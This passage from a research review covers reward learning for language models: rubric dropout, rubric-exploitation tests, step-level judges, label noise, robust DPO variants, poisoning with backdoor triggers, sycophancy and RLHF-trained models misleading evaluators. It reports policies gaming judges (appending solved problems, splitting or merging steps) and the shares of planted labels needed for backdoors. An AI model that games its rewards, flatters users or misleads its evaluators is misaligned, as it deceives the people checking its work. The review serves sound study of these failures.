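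The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on RubricHub, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gold judge, scored the models' answers to questions from two other benchmarks. The largest model's gold score in medicine peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score on the same benchmark kept rising to 72%. The table shows average gold scores between steps 400 and 600, after the peak.

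| Policy and subject | No dropout | About 30% of criteria dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, medicine | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

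Dropout mainly slowed the decline. In science, the largest policy peaked at 67.5% without dropout and 69.8% with half the criteria dropped, and both scores later fell by more than 15 points. Stopping at the peak would have been better than continuing with dropout, but developers need a reliable outside measure to know when scores have peaked, and the gold judge costs 20 times as much as the training judge.

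The smaller gains may be due to chance, because the researchers ran almost every setting only once. When they repeated the 4-billion-parameter medical run with half the criteria dropped, its score fell from 26.2% to 23.1%, slightly below that of the run without dropout.

Dropping too many criteria can also lower scores. With about 60% of the criteria removed, the largest medical policy scored 27.7%, lower than without dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. An alternative that gave more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most led to an even lower score of 27.0%.

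Random removal works less well when several criteria reward the same thing. If three criteria all reward a disclaimer and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes whole groups. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the main comparisons. The 2.8-point difference comes from the setting that the team ran twice, and in the other pair of runs ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

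Dropout can't add a requirement that the rubric lacks. The gold judge in these experiments also graded answers against rubrics, so the results don't show whether dropout prevents the losses that Mahmoud and colleagues found when they removed the rubrics.

### Testing rubrics before training

Developers often ask language models to write the rubrics, because experts are expensive. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such rubrics reward honest answers when the evidence can't support the requested answer. The benchmark contains 169 of these tasks, each with a fixed set of documents and a hidden list of permitted and forbidden claims.

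One task requires a single percentage for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence about hospital patients. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for answering 0.0%, treating a lack of evidence as evidence of no effect. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the documents give no such probability scored 36.

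For each task, a model wrote a rubric from the question and documents. Claude Opus 5 then read the rubric and wrote an answer intended to score as high as possible, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded this answer and an honest one. The researchers counted a rubric as exploited if the intentionally high-scoring answer scored at least as high as the honest one and Claude Opus 5, acting as a checker, found that the former broke the rules on permitted claims.

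Across 150 tasks, the share of rubrics that were exploited ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 5's to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini's. On 45 tasks the researchers had selected as difficult, it ranged from 36% to 98%. None of the 45 rubrics based on the hidden lists were exploited, so the tasks could be graded well. Telling three of the models to reward faithful use of the evidence reduced the share exploited on the difficult tasks from 36% to 22%, 42% to 36% and 67% to 49%. With so few tasks, chance could readily explain all but the last of these reductions.

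The rates depend heavily on which model checks for violations. Using the same 45 rubrics, designed answers and scores, Qin and colleagues found exploitation rates of 33% with Claude Opus 5, 76% with GPT-5.6-sol and 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test involved no reinforcement learning. The attacking model could read the rubric, which policies in training usually can't, but it didn't get repeated attempts with feedback. The results show that many generated rubrics have exploitable gaps, but not how often a policy would find them.

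Developers can use the same kind of attack to repair a rubric. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric whose only criterion is that the answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that also placed Paris in Asia would earn full marks. In the paper's method, one model writes a flawed answer that satisfies the whole rubric, and another confirms that the flaw matters. A third revises the rubric to catch the flaw, and the cycle repeats up to seven times.

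The repaired rubrics ranked the better of two answers higher in an average of 77.1% of pairs across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. The researchers also report that their rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 reinforcement-learning tests. However, the method can repair only flaws that its own models recognise, so any misconception they share with the policy will survive every round.

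### Does written reasoning make a better reward?

Rahman and colleagues tested whether a judge gives better rewards when it explains its judgements. They finetuned three judges from the same 14-billion-parameter model. One gave only a verdict on each mathematical solution, another first labelled each step correct or incorrect, and the third also explained each label. The judges' training examples came from another language model, which checked every solution 16 times and labelled each step by majority vote.

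Each judge then supplied the reward for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

| Source of the reward | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Random rewards | 29.7% |
| Judge giving only a verdict | 33.5% |
| Judge labelling each step | 34.0% |
| Comparison with the correct answer | 38.0% |
| Judge explaining each label | 41.1% |

The policy received only each judge's final yes or no, so the explanations could help only by changing the verdicts. Yet the judge that explained its labels was slightly worse at finding the first error in a solution, scoring 65.7 on a standard test against 67.5 for the judge that labelled steps without explanations. As Razin and colleagues found with scalar reward models, a judge's accuracy on a benchmark doesn't determine how well a policy learns from it.

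The policies also found three ways to exploit the written judgements:

- They added an unrelated problem that they had already solved to the end of their answers. The judge evaluated the added problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the real problems fell almost to zero.
- When the reward included the share of correct steps, they split simple operations into many trivial steps. With 40% of the reward depending on that share, a wrong solution with three correct steps out of four earns 0.30, and one with 19 out of 20 earns 0.38.
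- When the reward divided credit by the number of steps, they put the whole solution into a single step.

The researchers stopped the first exploit by giving no reward for text after the answer or for more than one answer. Training was stable when they used only the judge's final verdict and these format rules. They also tried a simpler method without a trained judge, which rewarded the policy for agreeing with the majority of its own 16 answers, but the policy eventually learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

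All three judges wrote their verdicts as text, so this experiment doesn't compare a generative reward model with a scalar one. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier work in which generative models did better, but say that researchers had mainly used them to choose among finished solutions, not to train policies. Qin and colleagues cite *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which reported relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench. Those gains were over rewards based on overall ratings, not over a scalar model trained on the same judgements.

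None of these studies compares a scalar and a generative reward model of the same size, trained on the same human judgements, by using each to train the same policy. They therefore don't show whether replacing a scalar reward model with a judge would improve the policy.

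## How much do random and planted labelling errors hurt each route?

People who judge thousands of outputs sometimes press the wrong key or misread a response. If these slips are equally likely on every comparison, they make the preferences in the data less clear without favouring any kind of response. Someone who wants to corrupt a model can choose which labels to falsify, so that the errors all favour the same kind of response. Honest judges can also share a consistent bias, which is a separate problem.

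### What random flips do to a 70–30 vote

Suppose a fault flips 10% of the labels at random. Of the 70 votes for A, 63 stay with A, and 3 of the 30 votes for B become votes for A, so A appears to win by 66 to 34. In general, flipping a share ε of the labels multiplies A's lead over an even split by 1 − 2ε, so here the lead shrinks from 20 points to 16. The table shows the effect on training, with a penalty weight of 0.5 and both responses equally likely at the start.

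| Labels flipped | Apparent vote for A | Reward gap | Share of A under the KL-penalised policy | Share of A when imitating winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0.85 | 84% | 70% |
| 10% | 66% | 0.66 | 79% | 66% |
| 20% | 62% | 0.49 | 73% | 62% |
| 30% | 58% | 0.32 | 66% | 58% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |

A stays ahead until half the labels are wrong. If 10% of the labels are flipped, developers could bring the policy back to 84% by lowering the penalty weight to 0.39. But no single weight corrects every pair, because flips shrink the gap proportionally more for strong preferences than for weak ones. With 10% flipped, the gap for a 99–1 vote falls by more than half, from 4.6 to 2.1, while the gap for a 70–30 vote falls by about a fifth.

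The ranking is this secure only because 100 people voted. If each vote has a 66% chance of favouring A, B has less than a 0.1% chance of winning a 100-person vote. B's chance rises to 27% with three voters and 34% with one. Many datasets have only one vote for each pair. Even without flips, a single vote would favour B 30% of the time, so most of the risk in this example comes from the split in opinion.

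A model trained on one vote per pair can still learn the right ranking by averaging over similar pairs. An explicit reward model may do this better than DPO on chat data, since Razin and colleagues found that it generalizes better to responses with different wording. None of the noise experiments below tests this.

When a model trains on live human reward, randomly flipped reactions slow learning without changing its direction. If an update raises approval from 50% to 52%, flipping 10% of reactions shrinks the measured rise to 1.6 points. Detecting the rise then takes about 7,800 reactions per version instead of 5,000.

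Labelling errors hurt filtering most when good outputs are rare. Suppose 50 of a policy's 1,000 outputs are good and people misjudge outputs 10% of the time. They approve 45 of the good outputs and 95 of the 950 bad ones, so about two-thirds of the finetuning data are bad. That is better than the policy's own outputs, of which 95% are bad, but much worse than error-free approval, which would let no bad outputs through.

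### How noisy are real labels?

Agreement ranged from 63% to 77% in the projects that Casper and colleagues cite. If every pair had one right answer and annotators made mistakes independently at the same rate, 13% to 25% of the labels would be wrong.

However, much of this disagreement may not be error. If annotators all had the same preference but mislabelled 30% of pairs, two of them would agree 58% of the time. Two people from the 70–30 vote who made no mistakes would agree just as often. Agreement rates alone therefore can't be used to tell mistakes from differences of opinion.

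Im and Li (2026), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study both labels flipped by mistake and labels that vary because the choice is close. They cite earlier estimates that 25% to 30% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness, are noisy. Existing noise complicates experiments that add flips. If 25% of a dataset's labels are already wrong, flipping 20% of all labels at random raises the error rate to 35%, not 45%, because some flips correct existing mistakes.

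### How much noise can training tolerate?

Im and Li's theory covers DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, in a simple case where every prompt has the same two possible answers, each one token long. The model represents each prompt as a point in d-dimensional space. Prompts where people prefer the first answer cluster around one direction, and prompts where they prefer the second cluster around another. The result depends on how far apart these directions are and on how tightly the prompts cluster, which Im and Li measure by a concentration γ.

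Im and Li prove that after a limited number of training steps on N comparisons, the share of new pairs that the policy ranks wrongly is very likely to be at most

c × exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

where c is a constant, provided that the flip rate ε stays below one half by a margin proportional to

((2 + γ)/γ) × √(ln N / N)

The first expression doesn't contain the flip rate ε, so more noise within the permitted range doesn't weaken the guarantee. Within that range, the error stays close to zero if the clusters are tight and well separated. More comparisons extend the range towards 50%. Outside the range, the guarantee fails, and the average error rises roughly linearly towards 50% as the flip rate approaches 50%.

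When the clusters are loose, the number of comparisons needed for the guarantee grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε is the fraction of labels flipped. This is because flips multiply the signal by 1 − 2ε, and the data needed to detect a signal grow with the inverse square of its size. By this rule, training needs about 1.6 times as many comparisons with 10% flips as with none, 6 times as many with 30% and 25 times as many with 40%. The number of live reactions rose by the same factor of 1.6, from 5,000 to 7,800.

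To test the theory, Im and Li finetuned Llama-3.1-8B on Anthropic's datasets of statements that do or don't express a given attitude. These labels are cleaner than those in HH-RLHF, so the researchers could control the error rate. They flipped from 0% to 50% of the labels, in steps of 5 points. The model's representations of the two groups of statements were farther apart for "willingness to make acausal trades" than for "desire to remove safety precautions", and accuracy on the former held up at higher flip rates. All three losses showed this pattern. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the groups better and tolerated more noise, while a 3-billion-parameter model did worse at both.

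Developers can therefore measure the separation before training to judge whether they need a method designed for noisy labels. But the theory and tests cover only how well a policy's implicit reward ranks pairs, and Rafailov and colleagues found that ranking accuracy had little relation to the quality of what DPO policies write. Im and Li also studied only offline methods, so their results don't show how noise affects a policy trained with reinforcement learning on a reward model.

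### Correcting for a known flip rate

If developers know how often labels are wrong, they can correct for it on average. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace the usual loss on each comparison with

((1 − ε) × loss for the given label − ε × loss for the opposite label) / (1 − 2ε)

With a flip rate of 10%, each vote for A counts as 1.125 votes for A and −0.125 votes for B. The noisy vote of 66 to 34 then becomes

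- for A: 66 × 1.125 − 34 × 0.125 = 70
- for B: 34 × 1.125 − 66 × 0.125 = 30

The correction recovers the original vote, and the best policy writes A 84% of the time again. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the corrected loss equals the noise-free loss on average, so flips no longer bias it. For a simplified class of policies, they also prove that the remaining error grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε) and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. At a 30% flip rate, developers still need about 6 times as much data to do as well as with clean labels.

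An earlier method, conservative DPO, adds the loss for the opposite label instead of subtracting it. For a flip rate of 10%, it gives the observed label a weight of 0.9 and the opposite label 0.1, which moves the vote further towards an even split. The table compares the three losses at this flip rate.

| Loss | How it treats the 66–34 vote | Share of A in the best policy | Effect of a single vote for A |
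|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 66–34 | 79% | The reward gap grows without limit, ever more slowly |
| Conservative DPO | 63–37 | 74% | The gap stops at 2.2 |
| Robust DPO | 70–30 | 84% | The gap grows without limit, and the push never fades |

The last column shows a weakness of robust DPO when each pair has only one label. Under ordinary DPO, a comparison's weight in the update falls from 0.5 to 0.05 as the reward gap grows to 3. Under robust DPO, the weight at that gap is still 0.17, and it never falls below 0.125, because the loss keeps decreasing as the policy moves away from the opposite label. The correction is right on average over many labels, but it can worsen DPO's tendency to extremes on any one pair.

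Developers also don't know the true flip rate. Chowdhury and colleagues choose a value by cross-validation, trying several and keeping the one that does best on data held out from training. If developers assumed 20% when the true rate was 10%, the loss would treat the 66–34 vote as 77–23, and the best policy would write A 92% of the time. If they assumed more than 34%, the votes for B would have negative weight, and no finite reward gap would minimise the loss.

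In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) propose DPO-PRO, which doesn't assume a flip rate. It estimates the share of people who prefer each response, then trains against the least favourable share within a chosen margin of that estimate. The margin is widest for close votes. With the robustness setting ρ at 0.1, a policy that favours A would train as though a 66% vote for A were 51%, and a 99% vote 96%. Uncertain preferences therefore have little influence on training, but clear ones keep most of theirs. The method needs several votes per pair or a judge's estimated probabilities, because with a single yes-or-no label the margin is zero and DPO-PRO is the same as DPO.

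These corrections can also be applied to reward models. Chowdhury and colleagues show how to do this with theirs, and they note that Wang et al. (2024) trained reward models with the conservative loss and got better results than standard RLHF on noisy preferences.

### Experiments with flipped labels

In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested several of these losses by flipping up to 30% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a dataset with about 27,000 training pairs of responses compared for safety. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and used a safety classifier to judge its responses to test prompts. The classifier judged 73.3% of responses unsafe before training, and the table shows the share afterwards.

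| Method | No added flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 57.1% | 60.8% | 66.3% | 69.1% |
| Conservative DPO | 60.3% | 66.2% | 67.0% | 71.3% |
| Robust DPO | 57.8% | 59.0% | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Dr.DPO | 17.0% | 19.9% | 24.6% | 32.0% |
| CompassDPO | 13.0% | 17.0% | 18.9% | 22.1% |

With 30% of the labels flipped, DPO lost about three-quarters of its safety gain. Its win rate in comparisons judged by GPT-4.1 mini fell less sharply, from 44.2% with no flipped labels to 41.8%. The win rate before training was 40.2%. With 10% of the labels flipped, the win rate was slightly higher than with none, so small differences in these results mean little.

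CompassDPO, the researchers' own method, uses the policy's implicit reward to estimate how reliable each comparison is. When that reward is much higher for the rejected response, training gives some weight to the opposite label. The method also limits the influence of the pairs with the highest losses. This helps if most of those pairs are mislabelled, but some may be difficult pairs with correct labels. The researchers found that too much intervention lowered performance.

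CompassDPO already led DPO by 44 points with no added flips, and its lead was 47 points with 30% flips, so the table doesn't show that its advantage comes from handling noise. The flip tests also covered only Pythia-2.8B, the model on which DPO achieved least. On Llama-3.2-3B with no added flips, DPO cut the share of unsafe responses from 66.8% to 11.3%.

A similar doubt applies to robust DPO. When no extra labels were flipped, 6.6% of Llama-3-8B's responses were unsafe after robust DPO, compared with 26.6% after DPO and 37.9% after conservative DPO. Robust DPO may have corrected for errors in the original labels. But the three methods rank in the same order by how strongly their losses push the policy, so robust DPO may have done better only for that reason.

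In *TLRS-DPO*, Ji and Wan (2026) flipped 20% of the training labels and measured the drop in win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0. DPO lost 8.7%, and their own method, which adds a penalty on individual tokens in rejected responses, lost 2.9%. Two competing methods lost 4.1% and 5.4%. They don't specify whether these are percentage points or relative losses. DPO's win rate on clean data was 62.8%, so it would fall to 54.1% in the first case and 57.3% in the second.

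In both studies, the researchers who ran the DPO baseline were proposing a rival to DPO. Neither includes a policy trained with a reward model that had learned from the same flipped labels, so the studies show that random flips reduce DPO's benefits, but not whether the reward-model route would have kept more of them.

### Why a few planted labels can be enough

Planted errors don't average out, because an attacker can place them where they all have the same effect. Most experiments study backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. Five planted labels among 1,000 can't overturn a 70–30 vote on ordinary prompts, but they are probably the only labels on prompts that contain the trigger, so no honest votes oppose them there.

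Rando and Tramèr studied backdoors in the reward-model route in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023). Corrupting 0.5% of the labels was enough to corrupt the reward model, but they had to corrupt a larger share for the backdoor to carry over to the policy during reinforcement learning, which they thought was probably impractical. They suggest that RLHF may be inherently robust to small amounts of corrupted data.

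Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) report in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* that an attacker needs to corrupt only 0.5% of comparisons, or about 212 of 42,537, to poison DPO, compared with at least 4% for the reward-model route. But the lower figure applies only when the attacker knows the model in detail and selects the most damaging comparisons. When the researchers corrupted comparisons at random, poisoning DPO took 4% to 5%. The table lists the thresholds.

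| What the attacker corrupts | Choice of comparisons | Approximate share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| A reward model, with a trigger | Not directly comparable | 0.5% |
| A policy trained on the reward model, with a trigger | Not directly comparable | 4% |
| A DPO policy, with a trigger | Random | 4–5% |
| A DPO policy, with a trigger | Selected | 0.5% |
| A DPO policy, without a trigger | Random | 50% |
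| A DPO policy, without a trigger | Selected | 25% |

The two rows without a trigger show shares of planted labels that had similar effects, not the smallest shares that had any effect. Even so, an attacker needs a much larger share to make the policy misbehave on ordinary prompts, where honest labels conflict with the planted ones.

The thresholds also depend on what counts as success. Pathmanathan and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of Llama 2 7B's responses from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, corrupting 0.5% of comparisons, selected for effect, gave an average of 3.42, and corrupting 4% at random gave 3.43. On a second measure, based on a reward model trained on clean data, the selected 0.5% had less effect than the random 4%, at 2.46 against 3.02. Harm rose gradually with the share of corrupted data, so a stricter definition of success would give a higher threshold.

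Training settings matter as well. More passes through the data and a lower penalty weight both made DPO more vulnerable.

### Do the thresholds rank the routes?

The two studies used similar data and both aimed at backdoors, but they differed in how the attacker selected comparisons and how they measured success, so their thresholds don't show that DPO is eight times as easy to corrupt as a policy trained on a reward model. With random selection, the DPO threshold is close to the one that Pathmanathan and colleagues give for the reward-model route. The 0.5% figure for a reward model also isn't equivalent to the 0.5% figure for DPO, because a corrupted reward model's errors still have to carry over to a policy.

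Selecting which comparisons to corrupt may help an attacker more under DPO than under reinforcement learning. Pathmanathan and colleagues report that selecting comparisons by the size of the reward gap gave no advantage in the earlier reinforcement learning experiments, while their own selection method gave a large one under DPO. But an attacker who knew more about the reward model might also have selected comparisons more effectively in the reinforcement learning experiments. The most damaging comparisons for Llama 2 7B had almost no overlap with those for Mistral 7B or Gemma 7B, so an attacker without access to the model would probably need to corrupt more data than the lowest threshold suggests.

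*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyses mathematically how many comparisons an attacker must add to bring the trained policy within a given distance of a chosen target. For the reward-model route with a KL penalty, the number depends on the penalty weight and on how far the target is from the reference policy. For DPO, it depends on the size of both policies' parameters and on how many comparisons the dataset already contains.

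Their results suggest that DPO's tendency to stay near the reference policy under attack, compared with RLHF's, grows stronger as the target gets further from that policy. This favours DPO, whereas the headline thresholds favour the reward-model route. The two findings are compatible because a backdoor may require little change to a policy's behaviour on ordinary prompts, while the theory concerns moving the policy as a whole.

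The theory's assumptions also limit what it implies for language models. Nika and colleagues assume simple reward functions and policies, and an attacker who knows everything about the training and can create whatever comparisons the attack requires. Their version of DPO adds a penalty that pulls the policy's parameters towards those of the reference policy. Basic DPO lacks this penalty, so it may not stay as close to the reference.

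To rank the routes fairly, researchers would need to train the same starting model by each route on the same corrupted comparisons, apply the same test of success to the resulting policies, and give the attacker equal knowledge of both systems. The experiments by Rando and Tramèr and by Pathmanathan and colleagues don't meet these conditions, so they show that both routes are vulnerable but not which is more so.

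### Limiting the damage

Developers may not notice planted labelling errors in their usual tests. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) analysed the internal features of two reward models to select a small share of training labels to flip. The reward models became much worse at ranking safe responses above unsafe ones, but their scores on ordinary chat hardly changed. In a separate test, they used the same analysis to remove doubtful comparisons, which improved the safety scores.

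Corrections for random noise offer little protection against planted errors, because they assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes a defence that doesn't try to identify the corrupted labels. For a simplified class of policies, developers can calculate before training how much flipping each comparison's label would affect the policy's updates. If they expect at most K flips, they remove the K comparisons with the largest possible effect. A gentler version gives these comparisons less weight instead.

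Yang, Xu and Lai prove a limit on how far any K flipped labels can move the policy from the one that clean data would have produced, after developers remove the comparisons with the largest possible effect. The limit includes the harm done by this removal, because those comparisons may also be among the most informative. In their experiments on three preference datasets, removal helped most when the attacker had concentrated on those comparisons. Developers must also guess K. If they guess too low, the defence removes less of the attack, and if nobody has attacked the data, they discard honest judgements without any benefit.

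## What happens when the judges err in a consistent direction?

Collecting more judgements reduces random error, because slips in opposite directions cancel out, but it doesn't reduce an error that most judges share. A reward model that predicted these judges perfectly would still give a higher score to the answer they wrongly prefer.

### A wrong answer that wins the vote

Suppose a question has a hesitant correct answer and a confident wrong one. Judges who knew the facts would all choose the correct answer, but 60% of the actual judges choose the wrong one. The standard error of the measured share is 4.9 percentage points with 100 judges and 0.5 points with 10,000. The extra votes make the estimate of the 60% more precise, but they don't move it towards the 0% that informed judges would give.

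When judges err in a consistent direction, taking a majority vote can make the result less accurate. If each judge independently picks the correct answer 40% of the time, a majority of five does so 32% of the time, and a majority of 101 only 2% of the time. Discarding judges who often disagree with the others would mainly remove the ones who were right. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) similarly argues that raters who work under the same conditions may have correlated biases, which quality checks based on agreement don't remove.

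The table shows how the vote passes through three routes, starting from a policy that writes each answer half the time, with a penalty weight of 0.5. The last two rows show what would happen if developers reduced the judges' error.

| Judges who prefer the wrong answer | Its reward minus the correct answer's | Its share under a reward model or DPO | Its share under imitation of the winners |
|---|---|---|---|
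| 60% | 0.41 | 69% | 60% |
| 30% | −0.85 | 16% | 30% |
| 10% | −2.20 | 1% | 10% |

At this penalty weight, the reward model and DPO exaggerate the majority's preference whether it is right or wrong. Imitation therefore does less harm than either when most judges are wrong, but it also helps less when most are right.

### Do people reward agreement?

The best-studied shared bias is a preference for answers that match the user's beliefs. Models that learn to give such answers even when the user is wrong are called sycophantic. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this bias in 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 describe how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then fitted a statistical model to find which features predicted people's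 choices.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response people preferred. People also favoured truthful responses, and no single feature changed the chance of a response being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. However, training can turn a small preference into a large change in behaviour. Suppose two responses differ only in whether they match the user's beliefs, the starting model is equally likely to write either, and people prefer the matching one 56% of the time. With a penalty weight of 0.1 on moving away from the starting model, the best policy writes the matching response 92% of the time.

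Sharma and colleagues also tested judges on 266 common misconceptions, pairing a persuasive answer that agreed with the user with one that corrected them. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeable answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the user's mistake usually scored higher than the agreeable answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

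Crowdworkers usually preferred the explained corrections too, though less reliably for harder misconceptions. They hadn't expressed the misconceptions themselves and couldn't look anything up, so their errors probably came more from lack of knowledge than from a wish to hear their own views repeated. The researchers also made the test deliberately difficult by using a reward model to select each agreeable answer from 4,096 attempts, so the results don't show how often ordinary answers fool people.

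These models are now old, but later studies have found the same bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested four newer reward models and found that they favoured agreeable responses about as often as people did, as we would expect if they had learned the bias from people's judgements. Language models acting as judges favoured such responses about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

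*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 saved versions of open models from different stages of training. Models that had only been pretrained rarely dropped a correct answer when the user objected, but every model with further training did so to some extent. Some of those later stages were imitation finetuning, so training on comparisons may not be the only cause. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers measure sycophancy without checking how people perceive it, so the tests show that models change their answers but not whether users would consider this flattery.

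### When training makes the bias worse

A reward model that sometimes favours agreement doesn't always make a policy more sycophantic. In Sharma and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning increased some kinds of sycophancy, while using the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 responses reduced others.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains when each result should occur. For a prompt that expresses a false belief, it divides the policy's possible responses into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. A little training makes agreement more common if the agreeing responses have a higher average reward than the corrections.

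The kind of response that wins more comparisons can have the lower average reward. Suppose an agreeing answer beats nine out of ten corrections by 60 votes to 40 but loses to the tenth by 99 to 1. Its reward is 0.41 higher than each of the nine and 4.60 lower than the tenth, so on average it is 0.09 lower. One very convincing correction is therefore enough to make training reduce sycophancy, if the policy sometimes writes it. With stronger optimisation, the highest-scoring responses matter even more, and a few agreeable answers with extremely high scores can make training increase sycophancy.

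A model that already gives the right answer consistently is harder to corrupt in this way. If it started out giving the wrong answer 2% of the time, training on the 60–40 vote would raise that to only 4%.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often publicly available reward models favour agreement when a user suggests a wrong answer to a question. For each question, they had a language model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with the reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of questions. As the theory predicts, best-of-n selection then made answers more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest, so an average over all questions could hide both effects.

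### Do policies learn to mislead their judges?

Agreeing with the user is only one way to win over a judge who can't check the facts. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training also teaches models to make wrong answers more convincing. They used two tasks:

- answering questions about long stories, where evaluators had three minutes to check each answer against the text
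- writing programs, where evaluators had ten minutes and could run their own tests

The researchers trained models with about 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning. For the story questions, they used either a reward model trained on judgements of similar answers or a general one trained on votes by users of the website Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

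Training made evaluators accept more answers but hardly made the answers more accurate. The table shows the increase in acceptance, followed by the false-positive rate, which is how often evaluators accepted a wrong answer.

| Task and reward | Increase in answers accepted | False positives before training | False positives after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
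| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. They also wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed all the tests the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained the models on actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem.

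In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and argued that errors in the set-up explain much of the result. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but training cut them to fewer than 500. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the story. The policy therefore usually had no way to find the right answer, and the reward models could score only how plausible its argument sounded.

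Chandna and colleagues repeated the story experiment using the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the policy learned so little, but the original decline in accuracy must also have had another cause, perhaps the older language model.

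*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on LessWrong, includes a reply from the original authors. They say that shortened inputs are common in reinforcement-learning software, and that they hid the stories from the reward model because people with little time can't check long texts either. The second point is true of many human judges, but it doesn't justify training a policy on questions the policy can't answer, because then it can improve almost nothing except its persuasiveness.

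The original study is therefore good evidence of what a policy learns when neither it nor its reward model can distinguish true from false answers, but much weaker evidence about ordinary training. The critics repeated only one of the three experiments and didn't use human evaluators, so they neither confirmed nor refuted the study's false-positive rates. They also accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

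*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a simulated shop. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, but the model used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

### Showing judges the consequences first

If judges err because they lack information, developers can give them more before they judge. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *RLHS* by showing judges what happened after someone followed the model's advice.

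In the main test, a customer asks a chatbot about three products. The customer might need a television with 8K resolution, which none of the three has. A chatbot that falsely claims one does may get a good rating at the end of the conversation, because the customer expects to be happy with the purchase. In the alternative method, a language model simulates the customer's decision and its outcome, and the judge rates the chatbot only after learning whether the television met the requirement.

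Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot can influence what a judge expects to happen but not a simulated outcome, as long as the simulator doesn't rely on the chatbot's claims. The simulator can still make mistakes. If it consistently overrates one product, training will favour advice that leads customers to buy that product.

A language model acting as the customer provided 10,000 training comparisons based on immediate ratings and 10,000 based on ratings given after the outcome. Training on the immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered the customer's true benefit. Training on the later ratings raised both. Using the later ratings improved results with both a reward model and DPO, as we would expect, because it corrects the judgements before either route uses them.

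They then tested two DPO-trained versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people. True benefit was −1 if the product did not meet the requirement and 0 if the person bought nothing. Otherwise, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
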